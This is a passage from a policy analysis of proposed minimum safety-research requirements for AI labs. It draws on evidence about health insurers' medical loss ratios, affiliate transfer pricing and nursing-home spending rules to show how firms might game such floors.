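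A 10% floor does much worse. After the same move, the lab owes 8 units, and the classifiers and relabelled research cover all of them, so it needn't do any real safety research. This is awkward for the AI Futures Project's cautious plan to start at about 5%, because a pilot that small could fail to increase safety research even if a 25% floor would succeed. A disappointing result would therefore be weak evidence against a higher floor. But a higher floor gives the lab more reason to find new ways to relabel work, so relabelling wouldn't stay at 9 units.

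A floor raises real safety research only if it exceeds what the lab already does plus everything the lab can plausibly relabel as safety. The regulator also has to count customers served through partners, or the lab will keep moving customers to them. Auditors have to recognise real safety work reliably enough that a lab isn't punished for doing it. There also have to be enough capable researchers, at the lab or at nonprofits, to use the chips.

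Even then, more safety research may not make AI safer. If the extra compute is taken from serving customers, the spillover into capabilities may offset some of the benefit. The quality of the research matters at least as much. In the example, the lab doubles its real safety research from 4 units to 8, but if trying to meet the quota halves the average value of that research, the lab learns no more than it would have without the rule.

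## Studies of the medical loss ratio: what happened to costs and prices

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 has required American health insurers since 2011 to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical claims and approved quality improvement. This share, called the medical loss ratio (MLR), must be at least 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for policies sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. Congress wanted cheaper insurance, and put the rule under the heading "Bringing Down the Cost of Health Coverage." The most careful study of the rule's first three years found that the affected insurers complied mainly by paying out more in claims, with little sign of a lasting fall in premiums.

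### How the ratio works

The US government's online rulebook sets out the calculation in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*. Its core is

MLR = (claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

The denominator also accounts for payments between insurers that compensate those with sicker customers. Small insurers get an allowance because a few very expensive patients can change their ratio substantially. The Congressional Research Service's *Medical Loss Ratio Requirements Under the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2014) lists further adjustments for plans with deductibles.

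These details can decide whether an insurer complies. Suppose it collects $100 in premiums, pays $4 in taxes and fees, and spends $76 on claims and $1 on quality improvement. Claims are only 76% of premiums, but the official ratio is 77 ÷ 96, or 80.2%.

Each insurer has a separate ratio for each state and type of market, so a surplus in Texas can't make up for a shortfall in Ohio. *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026), published by the health policy organisation KFF, explains that rebates depend on a three-year average. Averaging protects an insurer from paying rebates after one year of unusually low claims. It would do much less for an AI lab whose compute quadruples every year, because the latest year would make up about three-quarters of the three-year total.

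The rule also doesn't apply to plans in which the employer pays the claims itself. These plans cover about two-thirds of Americans with insurance through work.

Before 2011, 29 states had some kind of MLR rule of their own. State officials typically looked at an insurer's projected costs when they approved its premiums, but didn't check the actual costs afterward. In states with a minimum of 75% or more for individual policies, over 40% of customers were in plans that missed it in 2010. A safety floor could fail in the same way if regulators checked it against a lab's plans for the coming year but never against its actual use of compute.

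### A limit on the percentage

The federal rule limits an insurer's margin as a percentage of premiums but not in dollars. With claims of $80, an insurer may charge $100 and keep $20 for administration, marketing and profit. With claims of $100, it may charge $125 and keep $25. Each extra dollar of claims raises the permitted premium by $1.25, so the insurer may keep another 25 cents.

This helps only an insurer whose customers will pay the higher premium. But the rule also weakens the incentive to control costs even when premiums can't rise. Suppose an insurer charges $100 in premiums, pays $72 in claims, and spends $2 on staff who bargain with hospitals and question bills. Without those staff, claims would be $80. The last column below shows what remains for other overheads and profit.

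| What the insurer does | Premium | Claims | Rebate | Cost-control staff | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $100 | $72 | none | $2 | $26 |
| Changes nothing and pays the rebate | $100 | $72 | $8 | $2 | $18 |
| Cuts its premium to comply | $90 | $72 | $0 | $2 | $16 |
| Stops controlling costs | $100 | $80 | $0 | $0 | $20 |

Before the rule, the staff cost the insurer $2 and saved it $8. Under the rule, the insurer still pays the $2, but the $8 goes to its customers. It does best by letting claims rise, unless a lower premium would attract many new customers. In this example, it would need a quarter more customers at a $90 premium to do equally well.

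Regulators have softened this a little. Since 2020, insurers have been able to count in the ratio's numerator any savings they share with patients who choose cheaper providers.

*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) puts the argument into a formal model. An insurer chooses a price p for each unit of coverage and a level of effort e to hold down costs. A unit of coverage costs it β − e, where β is the cost with no effort. With a minimum ratio of k, the insurer must satisfy β − e ≥ kp, so the highest price it may charge is (β − e)/k. At k = 80%, an insurer that cuts its costs by $1 has to cut its price by $1.25. It may still make some effort, because a lower price sells more coverage, but it makes less effort than it would without the rule.

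They prove that total claims rise whenever the rule binds. The effect on the price is ambiguous because a higher minimum reduces the insurer's margin, which pushes the price down, but also discourages cost control, which pushes it up. The second effect can be larger, so a rule meant to make insurance cheaper could make it more expensive.

### What insurers did between 2011 and 2013

Cicala and colleagues tested the model using the accounts that insurers filed with state regulators for 2005 to 2013. They left out California, where most insurers report separately, and stopped before 2014, when the Act's other big reforms changed the market for individual policies.

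Because they couldn't observe what each insurer would have done without the rule, they took its average ratio from 2006 to 2010 and measured how far that fell below the new minimum. They then compared insurers below the minimum with those that already met it. The five-year average mattered because an insurer with one unusually low year will probably have a higher ratio the next year anyway, and relying on 2010 alone could have made that increase look like an effect of the rule.

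In the individual market, the low-ratio insurers had been spending about 71% of premiums on claims, and the comparison group 87%. The gap stayed roughly constant up to 2010, then narrowed abruptly in 2011. The table shows the estimated change at low-ratio insurers relative to the comparison group.

| Individual market | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of premiums spent on claims | +6.6 points | +8.2 points | +9.4 points | +7.3 points |
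| Claims per person | +4.8% | +9.5% | +11.2% | +6.8% |
| Premiums per person | −3.6% | −1.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |

Low-ratio insurers had paid about $1,645 a year in claims for each customer before the rule, so a 6.8% increase is about $110 per person. The increase was larger at insurers that started further below the minimum. By 2013, each extra percentage point an insurer had started below the minimum was associated with about 1% more in claims.

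In the market for employers' policies, claims rose by about 2%, but that estimate is imprecise. Many of these insurers were already close to compliance, and the older accounts combine small and large employers, which have different minimums. Cicala and colleagues report in the study's online appendix that the ratio also rose much less in this market.

The abstract states that "Premiums were unaffected." That is a reasonable description of the later years, but the data as a whole don't support so strong a claim. Over the full period, premiums fell by an estimated 2.5%, with a 95% margin of error running from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 2%. When the authors measure each insurer's distance from the minimum, instead of sorting insurers into two groups, they find a statistically significant fall in premiums. An insurer 10 percentage points below the minimum cut its premiums by about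 3% on average, though this effect faded.

The premium result also depends on how the authors handle earlier trends. Before 2011, premiums at low-ratio insurers were already falling gradually relative to those at other insurers. The authors assume this decline would have continued and subtract it, which removes much of the apparent fall. The claims result is less sensitive to this assumption because claims had also been falling gradually but then rose sharply.

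So customers may have got slightly cheaper policies at first. On the table's estimates, lower premiums account for about 40% of the improvement in the ratio in 2011, but less than 10% by 2013. Insurers can cut a price faster than they can renegotiate with hospitals or redesign a policy. This is a reason to distrust a one-year pilot of an AI safety floor, since a lab's first response might be quite different from the one it settles into.

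### Better insurance or lazier insurers?

The higher claims could have arisen because the affected insurers attracted sicker customers, made their policies more generous, or put less effort into controlling costs.

Sicker customers are unlikely to explain the increase in claims. Enrolment at the affected insurers rose by an estimated 7%, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Even if enrolment had risen by 20%, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than the old ones to produce the increase.

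There is some evidence of weaker cost control. Administrative spending per customer fell by about 14% at low-ratio insurers relative to the others, as the model predicts if insurers stop paying people to bargain with hospitals. But these figures start only in 2010, so they can't show whether the spending was already falling. They also include advertising and salaries, which an insurer could cut without affecting claims. Some insurers may also have reclassified administrative costs as claims, though Cicala and colleagues think insurers could not have moved enough to explain the study's results.

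The data don't show how generous each policy was, so the study can't separate better coverage from wasted money. Customers got something for the extra $110 if insurers had been offering stingy policies and now paid for more treatment, but not if hospitals simply charged more for the same treatment. Insurers' claims also differ from total medical spending, because patients pay part of their bills themselves. The authors explicitly decline to say whether the rule made people better or worse off.

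Their method compares two groups of insurers, so it would miss any change in costs that the rule caused at all insurers. This could happen if, for example, hospitals that won higher prices from one insurer then demanded them from the rest. Other parts of the Act began around the same time, including a requirement to let people stay on their parents' policies until age 26, but these would bias the results only if they affected low-ratio insurers differently. The authors got similar estimates when they compared insurers within the same state and year, and when they dropped nonprofit insurers, which they treat as exempt from the minimum.

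The same test would be difficult to run on a safety floor. This study had several years of accounts in a common format from 184 insurers in the individual market alone. There are only a few frontier AI labs, and a federal rule would probably cover all the American ones at once, leaving no obvious comparison group.

### Rebates and lower overheads

Earlier research was more favourable to the rule. The Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supports health research, summarises a study of 2010 and 2011 by McCue, Hall and Liu. At for-profit insurers in the individual market, the median ratio rose from 71.8% to 79.0%. Operating margins in that market fell from 1.2% to about zero, but they barely changed in the employer markets. The rule seems to have reduced some insurers' profits. But the study covers only one year before the rule and one year under it, so it can't show what would have happened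 anyway. McCue, Hall and Liu say that insurers raised spending, lowered premiums, or both.

Abraham, Karaca-Mandic and Simon (2014), in *How has the Affordable Care Act's Medical Loss Ratio Regulation Affected Insurer Behavior?*, give a good reason to be careful with such early figures. Insurers learned the final rules only in late 2010, so many may have paid rebates at first because they hadn't had time to change anything else. The later fall in rebates fits this explanation. Insurers paid about $1.1 billion for 2011, about half as much for 2012 and a third as much for 2013.

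Falling overheads can also make an insurer seem more efficient to customers when its total costs have risen. In the invented example above, the insurer saves $2 of overhead by sacking its cost-control staff, but claims go up by $8, so total costs rise by $6. Both the lower overhead and the higher ratio would look like successes of the rule.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers the rule, has estimated customers' savings in a way that has this problem. It took current claims and calculated what premiums would have been at the old ratio. In the example, claims are now $80 and the old ratio was 72%, which implies a premium of about $111. Customers pay $100, so this method would show a saving of $11, even though they also paid $100 before the rule. The method assumes that the rule had no effect on claims, which the later research disputes.

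A regulator could make the same mistake with AI by counting every extra GPU-hour that labs report as a benefit of a safety floor, even if each hour had become less useful.

Day, Himmelstein and colleagues reach the most sceptical conclusion in *The Affordable Care Act and Medical Loss Ratios*. They argue that the government's official formula inflated the ratios and made comparisons over time misleading, so they applied the same definition throughout to large insurers' filings with financial regulators. InsuranceNewsNet's *ACA Hasn't Cut Insurers' Rate Of Overhead Spending* reports their finding that nine companies spent 83.04% of premiums on care in the three years before the rule and 83.05% in the three years after.

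This result is mostly compatible with that of Cicala and colleagues, who also kept their definition constant. A company's national accounts combine states and markets where it was far below the minimum with others where it was well above. In Cicala and colleagues' data, the low-ratio insurers in the individual market covered 2.7 million of about 49 million people. A rise of 7 points for those people adds only about 0.4 points to the overall average, which other changes could easily hide. Day and colleagues show that the rule didn't transform the industry, but their averages are weak evidence about the insurers it forced to change.

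### Do companies above the minimum slide down to it?

A minimum might also encourage companies that already exceed it to spend a smaller share. Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe (2020), in *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, studied yearly changes in the ratio and concluded that plans both above and below the minimum adjust their ratios towards it. Plans above the minimum used the difference to increase their profits.

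This result is the most worrying one for a low safety floor, because labs might also treat the floor as a target. But part of the pattern could arise without any rule, because a plan that has an unusually expensive year, with a ratio of 95%, will probably have a lower ratio the next year. Evidence that the minimum caused the decline would have to show that ratios fell by more than they would have without it.

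The overall numbers don't suggest that insurers above the 80% minimum generally let their ratios fall toward it. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of individual-market customers in plans with ratios below 80% fell from 52% to 30%, and Cicala and colleagues saw very little movement among plans above the minimum. Zhao, an economist, reports that the average ratio in the individual market rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016. McGough and colleagues put claims alone at 93% of individual premiums in 2025. These averages make it hard to argue that 80% became the industry's target, though they reflect new customers and pricing mistakes as well as regulation, and some insurers' ratios could have fallen while others rose.

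### Rebates and quality in 2025 and 2026

Insurers still miss the minimum fairly often. They owed 8.6 million people $1.64 billion in rebates for 2024, an average of $192 each, according to CMS. Alabama had the largest total of any state, at $182 million, or about $610 per recipient. McGough and colleagues estimate from preliminary figures that rebates due in 2026 will be $759 million, which would bring the total since 2012 to about $15.1 billion. The record was $2.5 billion in 2020, after insurers raised premiums steeply in 2018 and then earned high margins.

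These are large sums, but a small part of the market. Mark Farrah Associates, a firm that sells insurance data, calculates that the 2024 rebates came to 0.74% of premiums for individual policies and 0.37% for small employers. Rebates don't capture the rule's full effect, because an insurer that lets its claims rise until it reaches 80% pays none. Similarly, if a safety floor produced hardly any fines, it could be working well, or labs could be padding their safety spending or compute to meet it.

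In *Provider-sponsored insurers, medical loss ratios, and quality ratings in ACA marketplaces*, Hua and Cho (September 2026) compared insurers' ratios with the government's one-to-five-star quality ratings. Insurers with ratios 10 percentage points higher had ratings about 0.15 stars higher. This link is weak, and it doesn't show that forcing a ratio up would improve quality, since better-run insurers may also spend more of their premiums on care.

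Hua and Cho's other main result is that insurers belonging to hospital or doctors' groups had ratings 0.65 stars higher than other insurers, yet reported spending $5.50 less per member per month on quality improvement. One likely reason is that their quality work is part of ordinary medical care, so they don't record it separately. Counting safety spending could similarly miss work at a lab that builds safety into its everyday engineering. Such a lab might report less safety research than a rival with a large separate safety department, and a floor would then push it to reorganise its work so that more of it appeared in the accounts.

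Another study from the same month, in the medical journal *JAMA*, linked rising premiums to health spending. Wicklund (2026), in *Health spending tied to rise in premiums, new study finds*, reports that the study counters the fear that insurers are raising premiums to pad their profits. This doesn't settle whether the MLR rule pushes up costs, because an insurer at the minimum can't raise its premium without higher claims. Its premium would therefore follow health spending even if it welcomed those claims.

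### How far a lab resembles an insurer

The strongest version of the argument about insurers, that a company can earn more by letting its costs grow, doesn't apply to a plain compute floor. The total regulated for an insurer is its income, so higher claims raise the amount it may collect from customers, whereas the total under a compute floor is a cost to the lab, which must itself pay for any unnecessary compute it uses to meet the floor.

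The study found that affected insurers didn't, on average, collect higher premiums. They seem to have let claims rise because they would have had to give customers any money they saved by spending less than the minimum on claims. This evidence is relevant to AI because a lab at its minimum has a similarly weak reason to use fewer chips for safety experiments.

Waste by a lab could be worse than waste by an insurer. Even when an insurer is careless, most of the extra money pays for treatment that may benefit a patient, but nobody benefits when a lab runs a safety experiment on twice as many chips as it needs. On the other hand, the insurance rule puts no direct limit on what a hospital may charge for an operation, while a compute floor counts GPU-hours. A lab therefore can't meet the floor by paying more for each GPU-hour, though it can still waste them.

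A floor based on revenue would give a lab an incentive much closer to the insurer's, especially if the lab had to refund customers when it fell short. Suppose a lab with revenue of $20 billion spends $3 billion on safety under a 25% floor, which leaves it $2 billion short. If the refund works as it does for insurers, the lab pays its customers $2 billion. It could instead spend the same $2 billion on padded safety work, which would be the better deal whenever the work produced data, tools or anything else the lab could use.

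The wording of the refund rule could make this far worse. If the law required the lab to refund money until its remaining revenue was no more than four times its safety spending, the lab could keep only $12 billion and would have to refund $8 billion. Spending another $1 billion on worthless safety work would raise the permitted revenue to $16 billion and halve the refund, leaving the lab $3 billion better off after paying for the work.

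The same incentive would exist if a government reimbursed labs for safety research and added a fee proportional to the cost. With a 10% fee, a lab that padded its bill by $100 million would get that amount back and earn another $10 million.

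## Audits and company accounts: relabelled expenses and payments to affiliates

An insurer can reach a minimum medical loss ratio by letting claims grow, but that is expensive. It can also change what its accounts show, either by moving an expense into a category that counts toward the ratio or by paying more to a company with the same owner. Some of the evidence comes from government examiners, who can establish that a particular insurer filled in its form wrongly, but seldom that it did so deliberately. The rest comes from researchers who look for suspicious patterns across many companies' accounts. They can often show that these practices occur but not which companies use them, and much of the conduct they describe is legal.

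### What counts as improving quality

The ratio's numerator includes "activities that improve health care quality" as well as claims. An insurer can count, for example, the cost of nurses who call patients after an operation to help them avoid returning to hospital. Like safety research, this category is worthwhile but vaguely defined, and a company gains whenever it can classify another expense under it.

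Suppose an insurer has $100 of premiums after taxes, pays $78.50 in claims and spends 75 cents on such nurses. Its ratio is 79.25%, so under an 80% minimum it owes its customers 75 cents. If it also counts 75 cents of rent and computer costs from the building where the nurses work, it reaches 80% and owes nothing.

CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022) describes differences in what health insurers reported as spending on quality improvement. Some counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of staff who did the work. Others added a share of general overhead, marketing, office space and vendors' profits, and some even included part of the cost of mainframes that mostly processed claims. CMS concluded that these extra costs had no traceable connection to quality, and the new rule excluded them. The current regulation, eCFR's *Activities that improve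 health care quality*, counts only spending "directly related" to such activities.

So for about a decade, two insurers with identical operations could report different ratios. CMS disapproved of the more generous accounting but had to change the rule to stop it, which makes this look more like insurers using a loose definition than proven misreporting.

Examinations of individual insurers have found definite errors. CMS's *Pacific Source Health Plans Final MLR Examination Report*, which covered the company's 2017 form, directed it to make sure that its quality expenses met the definition and didn't exceed what it had actually spent. CMS's *Tufts Associated HMO Final MLR Examination Report* also told the insurer to follow the definition, and to divide these expenses correctly between its markets. Together, the errors on each insurer's form changed customers' rebates at PacificSource and inflated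 several of Tufts' 2019 ratios. But the examiners also found errors in claims and other items, so the quality expenses may account for little of the difference.

In its *HMO Louisiana 2014 Final MLR Examination Report*, CMS told a third insurer to document its quality expenses adequately and allocate them accurately, although the errors hadn't affected any rebates. Labs should expect the same problem, even when their safety spending is real. A lab whose researchers split their time between safety and capability work could easily do the required safety research and be unable to prove it a year later, unless it had kept records during the work.

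### Estimates that err in the right direction

An insurer has to report its claims before all the bills have arrived, so it estimates what it still owes doctors and hospitals and counts that estimate towards the ratio. Suppose it has collected $100 in premiums and paid $76 in claims so far. If it expects another $4 of bills, it reports 80% and owes no rebate. If only $2 of bills then arrive, the true ratio was 78% and its customers should have received $2.

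Honest forecasters often make mistakes like this, and a cautious insurer might deliberately set aside too much. If insurers were also overestimating strategically, the mistakes should be more common when they save the insurer money. Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Accounting-Based Regulation*, found that insurers consistently overstated their estimates when more accurate ones would have triggered rebates. The pattern was strongest among publicly traded insurers, particularly those with poor financial reporting in general. They estimate that about 14% of insurers overestimated strategically, and that customers lost hundreds of millions of dollars in rebates as a result.

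This inference about intent is fairly persuasive, since ordinary caution doesn't explain why the overestimates appear where a rebate is at stake. It doesn't establish that any particular insurer cheated, and it suggests that most didn't, even though the researchers describe the oversight as lax.

Managed Healthcare Executive's *Insurers are overestimating costs, lowering rebates owed to policyholders* reports two remedies that Eckles suggested. Regulators could count only the costs an insurer has paid, or claw back the benefit of earlier overestimates. The first would be easy to copy for AI by counting only the GPU-hours that safety researchers have used, not those the lab has budgeted, reserved or promised.

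### Paying a sister company more

An insurer has a bigger opportunity when it owns the clinics, pharmacies or doctors' practices that it pays, because the rule limits the insurer's profit but not theirs. Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare’s Medical Loss Ratio rules* explains how the parent company can exploit this through the transfer price, the price one part of a group charges another.

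The invented insurer below sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the US government pays to cover older people. These plans have an 85% minimum, and an insurer that falls short refunds the difference to the government. The invented insurer treats some of its patients at its own clinics, which actually costs $18 for every $100 of premiums.

| Per $100 of premiums | Clinics charge $20 | Clinics charge $25 |
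|---|---|---|
| Payments to outside doctors and hospitals | $60 | $60 |
| Payments to the group's own clinics | $20 | $25 |
| Medical loss ratio | 80% | 85% |
| Refund to the government | $5 | $0 |
| Insurer's overheads | $8 | $8 |
| Insurer's profit | $7 | $7 |
| Clinics' profit | $2 | $7 |
| Profit of the whole group | $9 | $14 |

The group charges itself $5 more, a practice researchers call tunneling, and so keeps $5 that it would otherwise have refunded. The patients get the same care, and the insurer still reports a profit of $7.

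An insurer can use a contract with an affiliate to guarantee that it meets a minimum spending share. Becker's Payer Issues' *Vertically integrated insurers can exploit MLR rules* notes that Connecticut reported that UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest private insurer, paid its affiliate OptumCare a fixed percentage of Medicare Advantage premiums. An insurer that pays a sister company 85% of premiums for all its patients' care would meet an 85% minimum however little the care cost. Such contracts are also ordinarily used to give doctors a reason to avoid unnecessary treatment.

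Richard Frank and Conrad Milhaupt tried to estimate the scope for tunneling. In Brookings' *Profits, medical loss ratios, and the ownership structure of Medicare Advantage plans*, they calculated that between about 20% and 71% of large insurers' health plan spending went to related businesses. The 71% was at Kaiser Permanente, which owns hospitals and doctors' groups as well as health plans. In 2019 its Medicare Advantage plans reported to state regulators a loss of $24.6 million, while its hospitals, which received $20.3 billion from the Kaiser health plan that year, made a gross profit of $3.73 billion. The health plan's accounts therefore reveal little about the profits of the whole business. These figures don't show that Kaiser overcharged itself, and Frank and Milhaupt said that the extent of tunneling was unknown.

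Their follow-up, Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses*, compared plans from 2016 to 2019. Plans whose share of spending going to related businesses was 10 percentage points higher spent about $140, or 1.4%, more per member. That is enough to raise a typical plan's medical loss ratio by 1.3 percentage points. Adjusting for how sick the members were reduced the spending difference to $105 and made it less certain.

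Frank and Milhaupt call these results clues, which seems right because they couldn't see any transfer prices, and insurers that own clinics may differ from other insurers in many ways. They also found that plans that sent more than 10% of their spending to related businesses generally had lower ratios than the rest, although tunneling should have raised them. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because insurers close to the minimum also have the most to gain from tunneling.

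### A before-and-after test at the pharmacy

The best evidence is from drug insurance. The 85% minimum was extended to Medicare's drug plans in 2014, when several insurers already owned pharmacies. *Profit Regulation and Strategic Transfer Pricing by Vertically Integrated Firms* (Kakani, Yde and colleagues, 2026) uses a 20% sample of Medicare members' prescriptions from 2010 to 2016. For the same plan and the same drug, it compares the price the insurer paid its own pharmacies with the price it paid pharmacies it didn't own.

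Prices at the insurers' own pharmacies and at other pharmacies moved together until 2013, when the government published the detailed rules. Over the first three years of the minimum, prices at the insurers' own pharmacies rose by 9.5% relative to the others. Plans with ratios below 90% in 2014, which had more reason to worry about the minimum, raised them by 17.8%, compared with 2.9% for plans above 90%.

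The dollar amounts were smaller than the percentages suggest, because the steepest increases were on generic drugs. Kakani and colleagues estimated the extra spending at $1.2 billion over three years, about 2% of what these insurers spent at their own pharmacies. A quarter of it came from outside the companies, mostly from the government, which covers much of the cost of the most expensive patients. The study couldn't measure other ways of moving profit, such as higher payments to an insurer's own doctors, so the total may have been larger.

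Comparing prices for the same drug within the same plan rules out many other explanations, and the timing fits. But this is evidence of how an industry responded to a rule, and the researchers had no internal documents showing that a manager ordered higher prices to raise a ratio. Paying one's own pharmacy more also isn't in itself misreporting.

### Do insurers always overpay their own companies?

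Studies of doctors and hospitals are less consistent. Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, compared what UnitedHealthcare and other insurers paid doctors at Optum, UnitedHealthcare's sister company. According to Healthcare Dive, UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62% more than its rivals did in 2024, but it also paid other practices 38% more. Optum's relative premium was therefore 17% (1.62 ÷ 1.38).

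UnitedHealth rejects the finding. It said that it pays Optum in line with other providers and that the study "cherry-picks data and is flat-out wrong" (BenefitsPRO, 2025). Even if the study's figures are right, they can't show that the loss ratio was the reason for the higher payments, because the study doesn't compare prices before and after a rule. An insurer might also overpay its own doctors to weaken rival practices.

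Hospitals show a milder pattern. *Most Hospitals With Vertically Integrated MA Plans Charge Similar Prices* (Mackleby et al., 2026) found that 66–73% of hospitals with a sister insurance plan charged it about the same as they charged other plans. On average, sister plans paid 5.3% more than other plans for the same procedure at the same hospital.

The pattern reverses at outpatient surgery centres. Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures* reports a study of 2023 prices in which UnitedHealthcare paid $1,690 for a colonoscopy at centres it owned, while rival insurers paid the same centres $3,315. UnitedHealthcare also negotiated lower prices than its rivals at centres it didn't own, but the discount there was about 25%, compared with 49% at its own. For arthroscopy, a kind of joint surgery, the discount was about 25% at both kinds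 of centre.

Common ownership lets a company choose the prices it pays its affiliates, but it evidently doesn't inflate those prices everywhere. An insurer comfortably above the minimum gains nothing under the ratio rule by overpaying its affiliates. The difference between 17.8% and 2.9% at the pharmacies fits this explanation.

Insurers have a reasonable case for owning clinics and pharmacies. Brookings' *Mapping vertical integration in US health insurance* reports the view that integration helps doctors and insurers share data and coordinate care, as well as the concern that it hides profits. Hua and Cho found that insurers belonging to hospital or doctors' groups had better quality ratings. Ownership can also save money, because two separate companies each add a margin while a single owner needs only one. Kakani and colleagues found that before the minimum took effect, insurers paid their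 own pharmacies slightly less than other pharmacies. Integration may have made those drugs cheaper, and if so, the rule gave insurers a reason to undo the saving.

American Institutes for Research's *Medicare Advantage Fraud Waste Abuse Policy Options* (2026) accepts that integrating insurers and providers can improve coordination, but points out that data on ownership and prices are lacking and that regulations generally assume the two are separate. A regulator in that position can't easily tell a well-run group from one that is hiding profits.

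### Nursing homes in New York and Illinois

New York requires nursing homes to spend at least 70% of their revenue on direct resident care and 40% on staff who work with residents. According to LeadingAge New York, an association of care providers that opposed the law, it also forbids any surplus above 5%. The statute, on the New York State Senate's website, requires a home to pay the state any excess revenue or shortfall in spending. A home that is $1 million short therefore loses $1 million whether it hires nurses or pays the state. It can keep the money only by getting $1 million of other spending counted as care.

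The standards took effect in April 2022. According to AllSides' *Court upholds NY nursing home minimum spending mandate, under intense industry pressure* (2024), 130 homes challenged the law and a state appellate court upheld it. The providers' association had argued that the state's payments were too low and that there weren't enough staff to hire. The objection about staff shortages would also apply to a safety floor.

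A home can also get around a limit on its surplus by paying more to a related party. If it sells its building to a sister company and rents it back at a high price, its expenses rise and its surplus disappears, unless the regulator adjusts for the relationship. Inflated rent wouldn't help the home meet the 40% share for staff, because rent doesn't go to the people who look after residents.

Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, measured such payments in Illinois, which has required nursing homes to report their dealings with related parties since 2000. They studied 83 cases in which a home that had owned its building began renting from a related party, and 79 in which a home began paying a related management company. They followed each home for four years before and after the change, and compared it with homes that hadn't made the change.

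Property costs rose by $1,744 per bed, or 42%, although the homes stayed in the same buildings under the same ultimate owners. Management costs rose by $1,124 per bed, or about 25%. Spending on nursing and the health of residents barely changed, so it is unlikely that the homes were buying something better.

From these jumps, Gandhi and Olenski estimated that 36% of the rent and 42% of the management fees paid to related parties were hidden profit. For therapy, they found 2%, which was indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that overcharging for therapy is risky because the government can check how much residents received. It is much harder for an auditor to determine how much management a home has bought.

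The main result, from applying these margins to every home in the state, is that 68% of the industry's profits in 2019 were hidden in payments to related parties. The average home reported a profit of $137,632, but its owners made about $428,000. If the hidden profits had been spent on registered nurses, residents would have had about 36% more registered nurse time.

The 68% figure depends on some generous extrapolation. Most homes already dealt with related parties before the data begin, and Gandhi and Olenski assume that these homes had the same hidden margins as those that switched later. The margin estimates are also imprecise, with 95% ranges of 16% to 56% for rent and 12% to 72% for management. The conclusion that homes pay inflated prices to their owners' other companies is much more certain than the exact total. Gandhi and Olenski also think the practice is probably legal. Some owners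 told KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked* that they use sister companies for efficiency, but efficiency would normally lower costs.

### When a lab buys compute from its owner

Labs often get their compute from companies that partly or wholly own them. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's data centres, and Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic and own stakes in it. No lab has yet been subject to a binding minimum share, so the closest evidence on how a lab might use transfer prices to get around one comes from the insurers and nursing homes.

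A floor based on revenue would be the easiest to evade. Suppose a lab with revenue of $20 billion must spend 25% of it, or $5 billion, on safety. It buys a billion GPU-hours for safety research from a sister company at $3 each. If the sister company raises the price to $5, the lab's safety spending rises from $3 billion to $5 billion and it complies. The researchers get no additional computing time, and the extra $2 billion stays with the owner of both companies.

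If the rule measures safety spending as a share of the lab's spending on compute, a sister company that sells the lab compute can't increase that share by raising every price equally. It would have to charge more for safety work than for other work. If a lab uses 10% of its GPU-hours for safety, a safety hour would have to cost three times as much as any other hour to bring safety up to 25% of the bill. An auditor would notice that difference if the chips were identical. The markup would be less obvious if the sister company sold the safety team a "secure research environment" that included support and consulting, which are about as hard to measure as a nursing home's management.

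A lab has less reason to overpay a minority investor than a company with the same owners. In Illinois, nearly all the related parties had exactly the same owners as the nursing home, so an inflated price only moved money between those owners' businesses. A lab that overpays a cloud company holding 15% of its shares gives most of the money to outside shareholders, and would want it back through discounts or new investment. An auditor would therefore need to see all the agreements between the two companies, including those that don't mention safety.

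Tax authorities face the same problem when parts of a multinational company charge each other, and usually ask what two unrelated companies would have charged. Frank and Milhaupt want Medicare to apply this test using its own price lists, with prices agreed in advance where no good benchmark exists. For AI, the prices cloud companies charge outsiders to rent chips are a starting point, but a contract for a few hundred chips isn't a good guide to the price of a hundred thousand. Kakani and colleagues suggest regulating the profits of the whole group instead. For an AI lab inside a large technology company, a group-wide total would include the chips that run search and video. A 25% safety floor would then be enormous, and a 20% cap on capability research might not limit the lab at all.

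Counting GPU-hours avoids the transfer price, because a billion hours counts the same whether each one is billed at $3 or $5. New York similarly requires nursing homes to meet a minimum for nursing time as well as for the share of revenue they spend. LeadingAge New York's *Nursing Home Minimum Staffing and Spending Regulations Adopted* (2022) puts the minimum at 3.5 hours of care per resident per day, including at least 1.1 hours from a nurse. A home can't meet that requirement by paying a sister company more per hour. But the providers' association complains that the rule doesn't account for how much care different residents need. A minimum for GPU-hours has the same weakness, since experiments padded with unnecessary compute count in full.

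Measuring compute in physical units such as GPU-hours also requires a rate for converting different chips into a common unit, and labs can manipulate that rate. If the official rate counts an old chip as half of a new one, but the old chip does only a quarter as much work in safety experiments, a lab can move its safety team to old chips and get twice the credit it deserves. GPU-hours leave out salaries, so a rule that counts both researchers and chips would still need prices.

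Even when a rule measures compute instead of spending, a lab can distort its figures by moving work to related companies. A sister company could train a model on its own chips and then give it to the lab, so that none of the chip hours appear in the lab's total. An auditor would need usage records from the whole group to catch this.

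## Studies of firms at spending thresholds: research in China, social spending in India, training in Britain

When a rule sets a spending threshold, economists can look for gaming in the figures that many firms report. An unusually large number of firms just above the threshold shows that the rule has changed what firms report. If other items in the accounts fall at the same point, that would suggest firms have relabelled spending they already had. China has pushed companies towards a spending target for research, India for social projects and Britain for staff training. The Chinese evidence is the best available on relabelling, while India provides the best evidence on whether companies already above a minimum cut their spending to that level.

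### Counting firms near the threshold

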